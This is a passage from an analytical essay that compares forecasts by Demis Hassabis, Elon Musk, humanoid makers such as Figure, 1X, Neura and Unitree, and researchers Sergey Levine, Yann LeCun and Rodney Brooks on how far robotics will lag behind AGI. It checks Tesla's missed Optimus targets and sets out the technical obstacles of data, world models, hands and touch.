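In spring 2025 Hassabis told *60 Minutes* that robotics would have a "breakthrough moment in the next couple of years", with demonstrations of humanoids or other robots "that can start really doing useful things", according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. He repeated that timeline to WIRED in November, according to Semafor's *DeepMind deepens push into robotics* (2025).

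He was more precise at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), an unofficial summary of his Bloomberg interview, gives 18 months to two years for a breakthrough in physical intelligence (skill at moving and handling things). In the transcript in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), he similarly said that robotics needed more research but that he expected "breakthrough moments" over "the next 18 months or so".

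These forecasts hardly differ. The spring 2025 forecast of "a couple of years" gives a date of spring 2027, and the January forecast gives a range from July 2027 to January 2028. The date slipped by three to nine months, well within the imprecision of "a couple".

His AGI dates have moved more, and in both directions. In January 2025 he thought AGI was "probably three to five years away" (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*). By spring his estimate was five to ten years, and he told WIRED there was "maybe 50% chance" of AGI in that time, according to a transcript on Askhoma. He repeated the five-to-ten-year range at Davos.

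Hassabis then moved his AGI forecast closer. In May 2026 he told a Stanford audience that AGI would arrive in about 2030, "plus or minus a year", in a conversation transcribed by McDowell (2026). Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he said the same month that it could come in four years or even sooner. By October he had shortened this to two or three years and said he was "updating nearer and nearer", according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). That means 2028 or 2029, roughly what he had forecast in January 2025.

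The last two rows of the table reuse the robotics forecast from January 2026.

| AGI forecast | Robotics breakthrough | AGI | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Spring 2027 | 2030–2035 | −3 to −8 years |
| January 2026 | July 2027 to January 2028 | 2031–2036 | −3 to −8½ years |
| May 2026 | July 2027 to January 2028 | 2029–2031 | About −1 to −4 years |
| October 2026 | July 2027 to January 2028 | Late 2028 to late 2029 | About −1 to −2 years |

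For January 2026, the shortest and longest gaps are:

2028 − 2031 = −3, and 2027½ − 2036 = −8½

The gap has shrunk because Hassabis's AGI date moved closer to his robotics date, which did not change. If he has also become more optimistic about robots since January, the true gap is wider than the last two rows suggest. He may also have had a reason to stress early AGI dates. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that he used some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously.

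Hassabis also expects robotics to trail cognitive AI if the starting point is a less ambitious milestone than AGI. He told Fortune that AI agents able to take over whole tasks would really start to appear by the end of 2026. A robotics breakthrough in mid-2027 would follow about half a year later. His robotics dates are also closer to Amodei's than the opposite signs of their lags suggest, since Hassabis's range ends in early 2028, just as Amodei's begins.

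### Whether AGI needs a body

In a Davos interview published by Kantrowitz (2026) as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, Hassabis said AGI must have "all the cognitive capabilities" humans can exhibit, including the ability to produce a theory like Einstein's general relativity or a new genre of art. "On top of that," he said, "I'd add in physical intelligence". He pointed to the elite athletes who were in Davos that day and said robotics was still "way off" their level.

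In the same week, Hassabis predicted a robotics breakthrough within two years, but he was describing an earlier milestone. The breakthrough is a robot that can start to do useful things, and he expects it years before AGI. The later milestone is full human skill, such as controlling a body like a professional tennis player. By definition, this can't come after AGI, and neither can making coffee in Wozniak's test.

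Hassabis doesn't always include physical abilities in his definition of AGI. In a spring 2026 interview with the investor Harry Stebbings, transcribed by Versolexis, he defined AGI by the cognitive capabilities of the human mind and said DeepMind had "always been very consistent" about this. The October report also describes human-level cognition and mentions his "Einstein Test", which a machine without a body could pass. In the test, developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity.

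Hassabis's AGI date may therefore have moved closer partly because he dropped physical skill from the definition, which made the milestone easier to reach. But he may just have left it out of a short answer. The critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, compared the January definition and its forecast of five to ten years with the forecast of about 2030, and agreed with the slower one.

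A robotics breakthrough has to come before AGI if AGI includes athletic skill. If AGI is only cognitive, Hassabis's order is a forecast that could be wrong. He told Bloomberg there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, which leaves some chance that AGI arrives before the robotics breakthrough.

Hassabis has another reason for linking robotics to AGI. In May 2026 he said that "an AGI is going to have to understand the physical world", according to Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*. Understanding the physical world is a weaker requirement than moving well in it. For example, a person who can't catch a ball may still know where it will land.

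Hassabis thinks language models lack much of this understanding. In a conversation reported in 鉅亨網's *Google DeepMind執行長：5到10年AGI將至、衝擊力將是工業革命10倍*, he said the models don't properly grasp how objects move through space or what happens when objects touch. Like Physical Intelligence, he says such knowledge rarely appears in text.

His remedy is the world model, a system that learns to predict how a scene will change, including in response to an action. Google DeepMind's version, Genie, generates environments that a user can explore. A robot with a good world model could predict, before touching a cup, that it would tip over. Hassabis considers world models essential for robots that work in the real world and counts them among the handful of breakthroughs that AGI may still need, so progress on them would bring both useful robots and AGI closer. Robotics could benefit first, because a useful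 robot may need to understand only its own workplace.

The history of language models gives some reason to doubt this. Hassabis told the Stanford audience he was surprised that AI could learn language from the internet without acting in the world, whether through robots or in simulation. He suspects that language contains more information about the physical world than linguists thought, and that human testers add a little more when they rate a model's answers. If text and ratings can teach that much, a purely cognitive AGI might not need a world model and could come before the robotics breakthrough. Hassabis thinks AI will almost certainly need to plan in images, as people do, but he acknowledged to Semafor that it might "get around" this.

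### Data, algorithms and hands

Hassabis spent much of 2025 studying robotics. In the Bloomberg interview he named three obstacles:

- Algorithms have to become more robust while learning from less data.
- Hardware has to improve, especially hands. He said the work had given him "a newfound appreciation for the human hand", with its reliability, strength and dexterity.
- Data is scarce, and developers can create artificial training data much more easily for digital tasks than for physical ones.

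The last of these is easiest to see by comparison with mathematics. A computer can write a math problem, attempt it, check the answer and repeat this millions of times. To practice washing a greasy pan in the same way, a robot needs either a simulator that models grease accurately or a large supply of greasy pans.

The shortage of data and the weakness of the algorithms are one problem, which developers can solve by collecting more data or by building algorithms that need less. Physical Intelligence emphasizes the missing data, while Erdil suspects that people have a better way of learning than current algorithms do. Hassabis accepts both explanations. If he is right, an early breakthrough is somewhat more plausible, because progress on either data or algorithms would help.

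When Hassabis talked about world models in December 2025, he presented robotics mainly as a software problem. A month later he named three obstacles, one of which was hardware, specifically robot hands. The two accounts are compatible, since the other two obstacles concern learning, but the later one means that better AI alone would not be enough to solve robotics.

Software still matters a great deal in robotics. Kanishka Rao, an engineer at Google DeepMind, told Rogers in *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain* that a robot doing a backflip has to understand its own body, whereas a robot cooking eggs has to "understand the world". Better fingers would help it hold the egg, but it would still need software to control how hard it squeezes.

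Google DeepMind mostly works on robot software and relies on partners for the hardware. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* describes the company's models as "the intelligence layer to power any kind of robot." The company is working with Boston Dynamics on robots for car factories, and in 2025 it hired Boston Dynamics' former chief technology officer. Its Gemini Robotics 2 model, released in July 2026, controls the whole body of Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik. In November it released another model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety.

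Google DeepMind can try its models on many kinds of robot without building any, but if hands turn out to be the slowest part to develop, it will depend on other companies to improve them. OpenAI, by contrast, plans to make its own humanoid.

### From a demonstration to daily life

The breakthrough Hassabis described to CBS would show that robots can do some useful tasks, but people could disagree about whether it had happened. Rogers reports that Gemini Robotics 2 lets robots fetch snacks, change light bulbs and tie knots. On a generous reading, those are the demonstrations Hassabis predicted, and they came a year before the start of the period he gave. But The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* calls the system "impressive, and still slow", and Rogers writes that such machines still struggle with everyday chores.

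Nor would a breakthrough show that anyone could leave a robot to work alone. Hassabis told Bloomberg that an AI agent has to be good at a whole task before people can hand it over, and that 95% isn't enough. He was talking about software, but a robot's mistakes can be harder to undo. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, consider a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right:

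10,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 100 mistakes a day

The robot would need to be right 99.99% of the time to make only one mistake a day. A demonstration can also avoid tasks that don't suit the robot's hands, but a robot in a hospital or a home has to deal with whatever is there.

Hassabis has been much less specific about deployment. He told Bloomberg he expected prototypes in car factories over the coming year, or by about January 2027. Stellar Moments' summary of another interview, in which he discussed humanoids, has a heading that puts robotics 18 to 24 months from "prime time". The phrase could mean widespread use, but it may be the summarizer's own. Neither remark gives a date for large numbers of robots in regular work.

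Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, has given one for robots in daily life. Rachman and colleagues quote him as saying that three years ago he would have answered "Probably not in my lifetime", and two years ago "Maybe 10 years". He now thinks it will take five to ten years, which means 2031 to 2036. Compared with Hassabis's October forecast of AGI in 2028 or 2029, robots in daily life would come two to eight years after AGI:

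2031 − 2029 = 2, and 2036 − 2028 = 8

Tan was giving his own view, and an estimate that has changed so much in three years could easily change again. But it fits an older estimate from the same laboratory. According to Semafor, DeepMind's robotics chief said in 2021 that the field was ten years behind the rest of AI. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so if that gap had stayed the same, robotics would reach a similar point in late 2032, near the beginning of Tan's range.

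## Elon Musk and the robot makers: dates for products

Elon Musk runs both xAI, the lab behind the Grok models, and Tesla, which makes the Optimus humanoid. His dates for AI and for robots imply that robotics will trail cognitive AI by a year or less. His robot dates are much easier to check than Amodei's or Altman's because customers either receive the product or don't. Tesla has missed most of the robot dates that have come due.

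### A lag of a year or less

In April 2024 Musk told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably exist within two years, perhaps as soon as 2025. Later that month he told Tesla's investors that the company might be able to sell Optimus to outside customers by the end of 2025. At Davos in January 2026 he expected AI smarter than any human by the end of that year or, at the latest, in 2027. He expected Tesla to be selling Optimus to the public by the end of 2027. The Davos dates give:

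2027 − 2027 = 0, and 2027 − 2026 = 1

Musk's 2024 dates give a lag close to zero. Both forecasts slipped by one to two years between the two sets of dates, but the lag hardly changed. Amodei's lag would stay constant if his dates slipped, because he thinks powerful AI will design and control the robots. Musk schedules Optimus around Tesla's factories and chips, so his small lag may only mean he expects everything soon.

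His two milestones also differ greatly in difficulty. The first Optimus customers will be companies with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work, with homes coming later, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's annual meeting. A robot can be useful in a factory without surpassing humans physically the way an AI smarter than any human would surpass them intellectually. As with Hassabis, setting a high bar for AI and a low one for robots brings the two dates closer together.

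Musk has also tied robots to economic growth. In September 2026 Anthropic's economists published several scenarios for AI and the American economy, the most extreme with annual growth of up to 15%. Musk replied that this scenario would come true once humanoids were in mass production, according to Yeni Şafak's *AI set to boost US economy while widening income inequality*. The economists had left advances in robotics out of their projections.

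How many robots would that take? Without AI, the same projections put the American economy at about $33.5 trillion in 2030, and 15% of that is roughly $5 trillion. Tesla's first high-volume line is meant to reach about 1.04 million robots a year. If each year's new robots had to supply all of the growth, each would have to add:

$5 trillion ÷ 1.04 million ≈ $4.8 million a year

An average American worker produces about $200,000 a year, so even a robot that replaced four workers would fall far short. Either cognitive AI supplies most of the growth, or "mass production" means many more robots than this line can build. Tesla plans a second line, in Texas, but its target of 10 million robots a year is only a long-term aim. At that rate, each robot would need to add about $500,000, which is at least conceivable.

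### The Optimus record

Musk sets most of his Optimus targets on Tesla's quarterly calls with investors. The table follows several of these targets to December 2026, using reports of the calls by Electrek (2025), Tesla North (*Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025) and Lambert (*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, 2026).

| Stated | Target | What had happened by December 2026 |
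|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Possible outside sales by the end of 2025 | No outside deliveries |
| January 2025 | Several thousand robots built in 2025, under an internal plan for about 10,000 | Tesla published no count, but almost certainly missed it |
| January 2025 | Those robots doing useful things by the end of 2025 | Missed. In January 2026 Musk said Tesla wasn't yet using Optimus in its factories to any material extent |
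| January 2025 | Deliveries to other companies in the second half of 2026 | None; Musk now expects them around the end of 2027 |
| October 2025 | Version 3 unveiled in February or March 2026 | Tesla still hadn't shown it in late October |
| October 2025 | A line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026 | Most of it installed by October, with early production under way |

Humanoid.guide, citing Forbes, reports that Tesla missed its 2025 target of about 10,000 robots and had shipped none to customers. Musk's own forecast supports the claim about customers, since he expects the first outside deliveries in about a year.

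The claim about the 10,000 robots is almost certainly true as well, but it is a slightly unfair test, because Musk said in January 2025 that Tesla would "probably not" reach that number. Fortune (2025) reported the doubt along with the plan. He did confidently predict that several thousand robots would be doing useful work.

The German investor article *Tesla Aktie* finds that Tesla gives no figures for robots built or delivered, and Tesla Mag's *Optimus* finds no production number or price in the company's October 2026 filings. But two of Tesla's own statements make it very hard to believe that it had several thousand useful robots in 2025. When production began at its factory in Fremont, California, in October 2026, the company called these robots the "first production-quality bots we've built", in a post that ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reproduces. Lambert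 also reports that Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practice tasks because it has no fleet of robots collecting data the way its cars do, which it would have if thousands were already at work.

Musk's target year for outside sales of Optimus has stayed at 2027 since January, but the intended customers have changed. At Davos in January he expected sales to the public by the end of that year. By October the same date applied to companies with industrial jobs, which means households would have to wait longer. At the annual meeting on 3 December he said customers could probably get Optimus "in about a year", according to Fakti.bg's *Musk announces new timelines for robotaxis, Optimus humanoid and Tesla chips*.

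Reports of the October call also differ in how much of Musk's caution they keep. According to ETV Bharat's headline, he is eyeing 20,000 robots a week by 2027. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, says more carefully that customer shipments could be ready next year. Musk had said reaching 20,000 a week would take at least a year and possibly longer, because parts of the design were still changing. The end of 2027 is therefore the earliest date he gave for full production. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) sensibly treats nearly everything announced in December as a target.

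The reasons for the delay are more relevant to the robotics lag than the delay itself. On the October call, Musk said Tesla still had to solve the AI, the electromechanical design and reliability, including making sure a robot doesn't wear out after a month. One of his engineers singled out the hand, along with custom gears that might not last. Musk agreed about the hand, whose fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and can't heal as human skin does.

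Hassabis came to a similar view of hands after a year of studying robotics. Tesla's trouble fits less well with Patel's view that only the controller is missing, although Tesla lacks the controller too. iProfesional's *Así es el plan de Tesla para producir robots humanoides* reports that Musk thinks Optimus still needs work before it can handle open-ended tasks, which don't follow a fixed sequence of instructions. In October he promised a video of unscripted tasks within a month or two. The robots will then learn at what Tesla calls the Optimus Academy, first from human data and later by practicing in simulation and in the real world.

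MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* reports that at the December meeting Musk expected large-scale production of a useful robot around the fourth quarter of 2027, and warned that this was substantially harder than building prototypes. He has been right about the difficulty of manufacturing.

### Four other makers

Brett Adcock, the founder of Figure, said in early 2025 that his company could ship 100,000 humanoids over the following four years. Figure later announced a factory that could initially build up to 12,000 a year, or at most 48,000 over four years at that rate. Reaching 100,000 by 2029 would require a much larger factory.

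Figure, however, has put robots to work. In November 2025 it reported that its second-generation humanoid had spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where it loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds, and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. Figure described the work as autonomous, not teleoperated. This is better evidence than a stage demonstration because the parts had to be in the right place for a real production line. But the robot repeated a single task, of a kind that ordinary factory robots have done for decades. Figure published no price with these results, so they don't show whether the robot cost less than a person.

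1X promised something closer to Altman's personal robot. In October 2025 the company, led by Bernt Børnich, opened orders for NEO, a humanoid for the home. It cost $20,000, or $499 a month, and 1X promised the first American deliveries in 2026. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch, a person in another room operated it for every task she saw, and it took five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher.

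Børnich told Stern that NEO would do most household tasks by itself in 2026, though the quality of its work would vary. For chores it doesn't know, an owner can schedule a 1X employee to operate the robot and see through its cameras. He said early customers would have to be comfortable with this. The arrangement gives 1X the data that robots lack, but it also lets the company keep its delivery promise with a robot that a person controls remotely, in which case cognitive AI would contribute very little to the housework.

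The five minutes are also evidence about the hardware. If a robot is that slow at loading a dishwasher with a human controlling it, a better AI controller won't necessarily make it fast. Some of the delay may come from the operator's headset and controls, which give much less sense of touch than a hand does, and Stern's test can't separate that delay from any caused by the robot's body. The test is still evidence against the idea that teleoperation already shows today's robot bodies to be productive, at least in a kitchen.

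David Reger, who heads the German company Neura Robotics, has made the boldest forecast of the group. In August 2026 he said that physical AI and robots would take over every physical task in the next two to five years (2028 to 2031) and that there would "be no exceptions", according to Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*. Taken literally, this includes plumbing, surgery and hairdressing, and is a stronger claim about robots than any that Amodei, Altman or Hassabis has made.

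Reger's business plan is much more modest. TecnoAndroid's *Neura Robotics* reports that the company has orders worth more than €1.5 billion and aims for about €30 billion of revenue in 2030, twenty times as much. At an illustrative €50,000 per robot, €30 billion would pay for 600,000 robots. Reger expects about 120 million workers in the United States, China, continental Europe, Japan and South Korea to retire by 2030. If each robot replaced one of them, Neura's robots would cover half a percent:

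600,000 ÷ 120,000,000 = 0.005

Other companies will sell robots too, but a robot that could do every physical task would be worth buying in far greater numbers. The two figures are consistent only if Reger means that robots will be able to do every task long before they are actually used for all of them.

He also describes a large technical gap. Robots still lack a fast nervous system, with reflexes that tighten a grip when an object starts to slip, and vision is too slow to do this. Neura is working on the problem with the chip company Qualcomm. Its strongest evidence of progress is that the time needed to train a robot for a job fell from 60 hours to 14 in three months, and Reger expects it to fall to three or four hours. These are the company's own figures, and shorter training times are weak evidence of progress on jobs that robots can't yet learn with any amount of training. Orders also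 don't show how many robots have been delivered.

Unitree, of Hangzhou, China, has sold far more humanoids than Tesla while promising less. It introduced its G1 in 2024 at $16,000 and the smaller R1 in 2025 at $5,900, and it reported shipping more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. *Tesla Aktie* notes that Tesla has no delivery figures for humanoids, while Chinese rivals such as Unitree already report revenue from them.

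Most of those robots went to universities, laboratories and developers that wanted a machine to experiment on. A G1 comes with a handheld controller, and an owner who wants it to do a job largely has to supply the software. Unitree could therefore deliver thousands of humanoids without solving the problem that is delaying Optimus. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in August 2025 that hardware was good enough and that AI models were the main obstacle, which is almost the opposite of Tesla's complaint about hands. The two companies' customers probably explain much of the difference, because a research robot doesn't have to survive a year of factory shifts.

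### A researcher's five years

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, was reluctant to give a year. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he said he thinks less about when the work will be finished than about when a "flywheel" starts. In this flywheel, robots become good enough to do something people want, then improve from the experience they collect in use. He hoped it would start in one or two years, but found it hard to say.

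Patel asked Levine when a robot would be able to run a house as well as a human housekeeper. Levine would say only that it would take fewer than ten years, so Patel asked whether his median was more than five. "I think five is a good median," Levine said. The summary above the interview gives this as a median estimate of 2030, which is correct but sounds much firmer than the conversation was.

Levine's endpoint is a robot housekeeper, which is much clearer than "robotics". The robot would take one instruction covering dinner at six, laundry on Saturdays and a weekly check-in about the shopping, and then work for six months or a year. He thinks this requires no profoundly new ideas, but researchers will need some luck and will have to combine existing ideas, which can be just as hard as coming up with new ones. At the time of the interview, his company's robots could fold laundry and try to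 clean an unfamiliar kitchen, which he called the very beginning.

Levine expects people to give robots more responsibility gradually, as programmers did with coding assistants. The assistants first completed a line or a function and later took on larger pieces of work. A robot might start by making coffee and eventually run the coffee shop. In the meantime it would work alongside a person, who could correct it in ordinary language. When Patel asked what share of physical work robots would do in five years, Levine declined to guess.

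Patel's best objection was self-driving cars, which gave impressive demonstrations early on but took more than a decade to reach the public. Five years to a good household robot might mean five years to a demonstration and another ten to a product. Levine answered that machine perception is far better than it was then and that language models now supply some common sense, such as what happens on a slippery floor. He added that a robot can usually recover from its mistakes. If it folds a shirt badly, it can try again and learn from the attempt, whereas a car that makes a mistake may crash.

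This answer works better for laundry than for a whole house. A housekeeper also uses a stove, carries knives and works around small children, and Levine accepts that some tasks are safety-critical. His gradual start handles this well, since people can keep doing the dangerous jobs themselves. But the five years refer to the full housekeeper, which has to do those jobs too.

Levine gave no date for AGI, so his forecast doesn't specify a lag. Measured against Amodei's range of 2027 to 2029 for powerful AI, a robot housekeeper in 2030 would come one to three years later. A forecast that implies such a short lag can therefore come from someone who knows robotics well. Levine has a company to fund, which may favor optimism, but he raised his doubts unprompted and gave the estimate only when pressed.

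### The suppliers

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has been inconsistent about when the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics will arrive. In January 2025 he said it was around the corner. A year later an Nvidia press release quoted him as saying it "is here", but in his speech at the same event he said it was "nearly here", as Fortune pointed out. In July 2026 Altman reportedly put it two or three years away.

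Huang and Altman may agree about the technology. Altman's version of the moment requires a robot that the public can try, whereas Huang set no test for his and pointed to models that can understand the real world, reason and plan actions. Fortune points out that the models behind ChatGPT had existed for several years before its release, and that the moment came when a company gave people an easy way to use them. If the same holds for robotics, better models alone would not be enough, and Huang's moment could arrive years before Altman's.

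Rene Haas, chief executive of the chip designer Arm, told a Fortune conference in December 2025 that robots would replace "large sections of factory work" in the next five years, or by about the end of 2030. He expected this because factories could reprogram the new robots for different tasks, while today's machines each suit one purpose. Maruccia gives a stronger version of the prediction in *Arm CEO says physical AI will replace most factory workers*, where humanoids take over most factory jobs in five to ten years. "Large sections" could be well under half, and a robot that takes over part of a job doesn't always replace the worker.

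Haas's argument shows why a general-purpose robot would be valuable, but it doesn't support his five-year estimate. A factory doesn't gain much from reprogramming a humanoid in an afternoon if the robot's fingers wear out in a month. Levine, who knows more about what robots can do, refused to estimate when Haas's prediction would come true.

### Forecasts one can check

Lab leaders usually date a capability relative to AGI. They seldom name a task, price or quantity, and when Altman mentions a million humanoids, he gives no year. Robot makers seldom mention AGI, but they name a machine, often with a price or number of units, and their target dates are within a year or two. By January 2026, one could say that Tesla had failed to put several thousand useful robots to work, whereas Amodei's range for robotics runs to 2031, and people may still argue then about whether robotics has "been revolutionized".

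Musk makes claims about both products and capability, and Reger in effect does too, since "every physical task" names no product. When they talk about capability, they are just as hard to hold to account as the laboratory heads. Claims about products are clearer by nature, and robot makers aren't necessarily more careful.

A speaker's product also affects which dates are useful to him. Investors in Tesla are paying for future products, and *Tesla Aktie* notes that the stock market's valuation of Optimus rests almost entirely on expectations. In January 2025 Musk predicted that the robot could eventually bring in more than $10 trillion of revenue, according to Fortune (2025). At the December 2026 meeting he said it might provide about 80% of Tesla's revenue, although he called this a rough guess. 中财网's *马斯克股东会上：Optimus或贡献特斯拉80%收入* (2026) adds that he imagined robots building houses and more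 robots, and thought that a company good at scaling AI and robots could be worth more than the whole American economy. Shareholders today would value such a prospect much less if it were far off, so Musk has a strong reason to predict early dates. Missing a date hurts him less than setting a distant one, as long as investors accept the next date.

A company selling robots directly has a similar reason to promise early delivery, but its customers find out sooner if the promise isn't kept. Someone who orders a $20,000 robot expects it to arrive and do the dishes. Børnich may have been so open about remote operators because buyers would have discovered them anyway. Unitree can avoid the problem by selling to people who don't expect the robot to do housework.

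Chip companies can be vaguer about dates. Nvidia supplies robot makers with chips, models and simulators but doesn't build robots, so it earns money while they are still developing theirs. It may have sold to both Figure and Tesla, whichever succeeds. It is also an investor in Neura. Huang benefits when many companies believe the moment is near, and he loses little if a particular robot is late. Arm likewise gains if robots need more processors, whichever company builds the robots.

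Anthropic sells only software, so it has less at stake in robot dates than a robot maker does, which is one reason to give Amodei's forecast some weight. But it also lacks experience making durable robot hardware, such as a hand that lasts a year. OpenAI is starting to build humanoids, so Altman's robot dates will increasingly be about his own product.

Tesla's missed targets don't by themselves refute Amodei's or Altman's forecasts. A product can be late because a gear wears out, a supplier fails or engineers redesign the fingers, even if the AI is ready. A company can also decide that a capable robot is too expensive to sell. A delivery doesn't confirm a forecast of capability either, because a teleoperated NEO counts as a sale but is little evidence of whether AI can control a robot.

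The missed dates are still evidence, but their weight depends on their cause. Musk lists the AI among the unsolved problems, so the misses count somewhat against anyone who thought that robot control was nearly finished in 2025, which they wouldn't if the factory were the only cause of delay. They count more against forecasts that allow little time for hardware, such as Amodei's year or two. Tesla took about five years to go from announcing Optimus to early production, and it still doesn't consider the hands reliable.

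Amodei could point to the help he expects from powerful AI. He could also reply that work on robot bodies is already under way, so the year or two doesn't have to cover all of it. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, robot makers will have had seven years since Tesla's announcement to find out which parts break.

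## Yann LeCun, Rodney Brooks and the case for a long lag

Yann LeCun and Rodney Brooks both think robots lack something that training today's models on more of the same data won't provide. LeCun thinks they lack an AI that understands how the physical world behaves, and Brooks thinks they lack a sense of touch. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate another reason for a long lag, which is that the world may have too few durable robots even if AI is ready to control them.

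### A model of the physical world

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. He was chief AI scientist at Meta until November 2025, when he left to found AMI Labs. He accepts that language models are good at code and mathematics, but does not accept that they understand physical events. In DCNews' *Modelele actuale de AI „nu sunt inteligente”*, he gives the example of a pen held upright on its tip. Even a small child knows that the pen will fall when you let go, though nobody can say which way. LeCun says a language model would make a single prediction from patterns in its training data and probably be wrong.

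This is a weak example, since a chatbot can explain in words that the pen will fall in an unpredictable direction. The argument works better for a robot, which has to predict from camera images, many times a second, what will happen if it moves its arm. It can't predict every detail of the next image. AMI's system, called JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), therefore reduces a scene to an abstract summary and predicts how an action would change the summary. It would predict that the pen falls, but not in which direction.

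LeCun thinks humanoid companies have no such model. In early 2025, in PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*, he said people can build robots but can't "get them to be smart enough". According to an unofficial summary by Stellar Moments, he said at Davos in January 2026 that the companies compute their robots' kung fu moves and backflips in advance, and that "absolutely none of them" know how to make the robots smart enough to be useful. Another speaker, the computer-vision researcher Marc Pollefeys, defended the practical value of current methods. Figure's robot at BMW is some evidence for Pollefeys's view, but LeCun presumably means robots that can do more than one task.

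LeCun made his latest statement in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world. He pointed out that nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions, whereas a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours. The teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects move, but this partly supports LeCun's point, because a robot lacks that experience.

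LeCun has given one date for the missing method, 2027. In July he told the BBC that AMI would refine its model for the rest of 2026 and that he wanted to start using it the following year, at first in industry, according to tportal's *ChatGPT, Claude i Gemini nisu budućnost AI-a u robotima*. He gave no date for a generally useful robot, which could come long after the model's first industrial use.

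LeCun also expects cognitive AI to be late. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end. In The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he grants that they will have many uses in programming but says this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". LeCun (2026) wrote on X in April that a future full of robots also needs AI that understands the physical world. Human-level AI and useful robots therefore depend on the same missing method and might arrive close together, even if both are late. The lag he expects is long only if it is measured from something language models can already do, such as writing code.

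Someone can agree with LeCun about what is missing and still expect a short lag. Hassabis also considers world models essential, yet he expects a robotics breakthrough by early 2028. Amodei would probably answer that practice on games and simulated robots can teach a model what text leaves out. LeCun has also underestimated language models. In early 2025 he said that scaling was "saturating", but models kept improving quickly on OSWorld, which tests how well they operate a computer. He could fairly reply that he considers this kind of work easy for machines.

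### What a video leaves out

Brooks co-founded iRobot, which has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. He has worked on humanoids since 1992, and another of his companies, Rethink Robotics, sold thousands of humanoids without legs, many to factories. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors who expect humanoids to take over soon have asked him why he bothers. He therefore has a commercial reason to doubt humanoids, and he also has far more experience selling robots than the lab leaders.

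In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, Brooks argued that companies such as Figure and Tesla can't teach robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people at work. He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbles and takes about four times as long, although she can see the matches and still feel forces in the rest of her hand.

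The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some of them detect the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip. A video doesn't record any of this. Teleoperation doesn't record much of it either, because the operator feels little or nothing of what the robot touches.

Brooks was surprised, as Hassabis was, that language models learned language without seeing or touching anything, but he doubts that enough video could teach dexterity in the same way. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because people already knew how to put each into a suitable form. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs, and speech recognition starts from similar processing. Image recognition used networks modeled on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Writing was already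 a way of storing language. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back, so robot makers lack both a large archive of touch and a good format for one.

This is a good reason to doubt that video alone will be enough, but it doesn't show that a robot needs humanlike touch. Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion between Cotra and Lee, mentions the argument that self-driving cars use radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, to make up for the limits of cameras. A robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared in the same way. When one of Brooks's readers made a similar suggestion, Brooks replied that he didn't object to other sensors, only to relying on ordinary cameras.

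This is a large concession, because if companies add better sensors, Brooks's argument no longer implies that they will fail, only that they have been collecting the wrong data and must start again. Researchers at MIT have begun to collect better data with a device that attaches a robot hand to a person's hand. The robot hand has touch sensors, and the wearer feels forces at the joints while controlling it. Brooks welcomes this but thinks it is still a long way from capturing everything a hand does.

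Another reader pointed to a woman who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that she is a law clerk and that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. Without touch, a person can't reach into the inner pocket of a bag and pick out the right object by feel.

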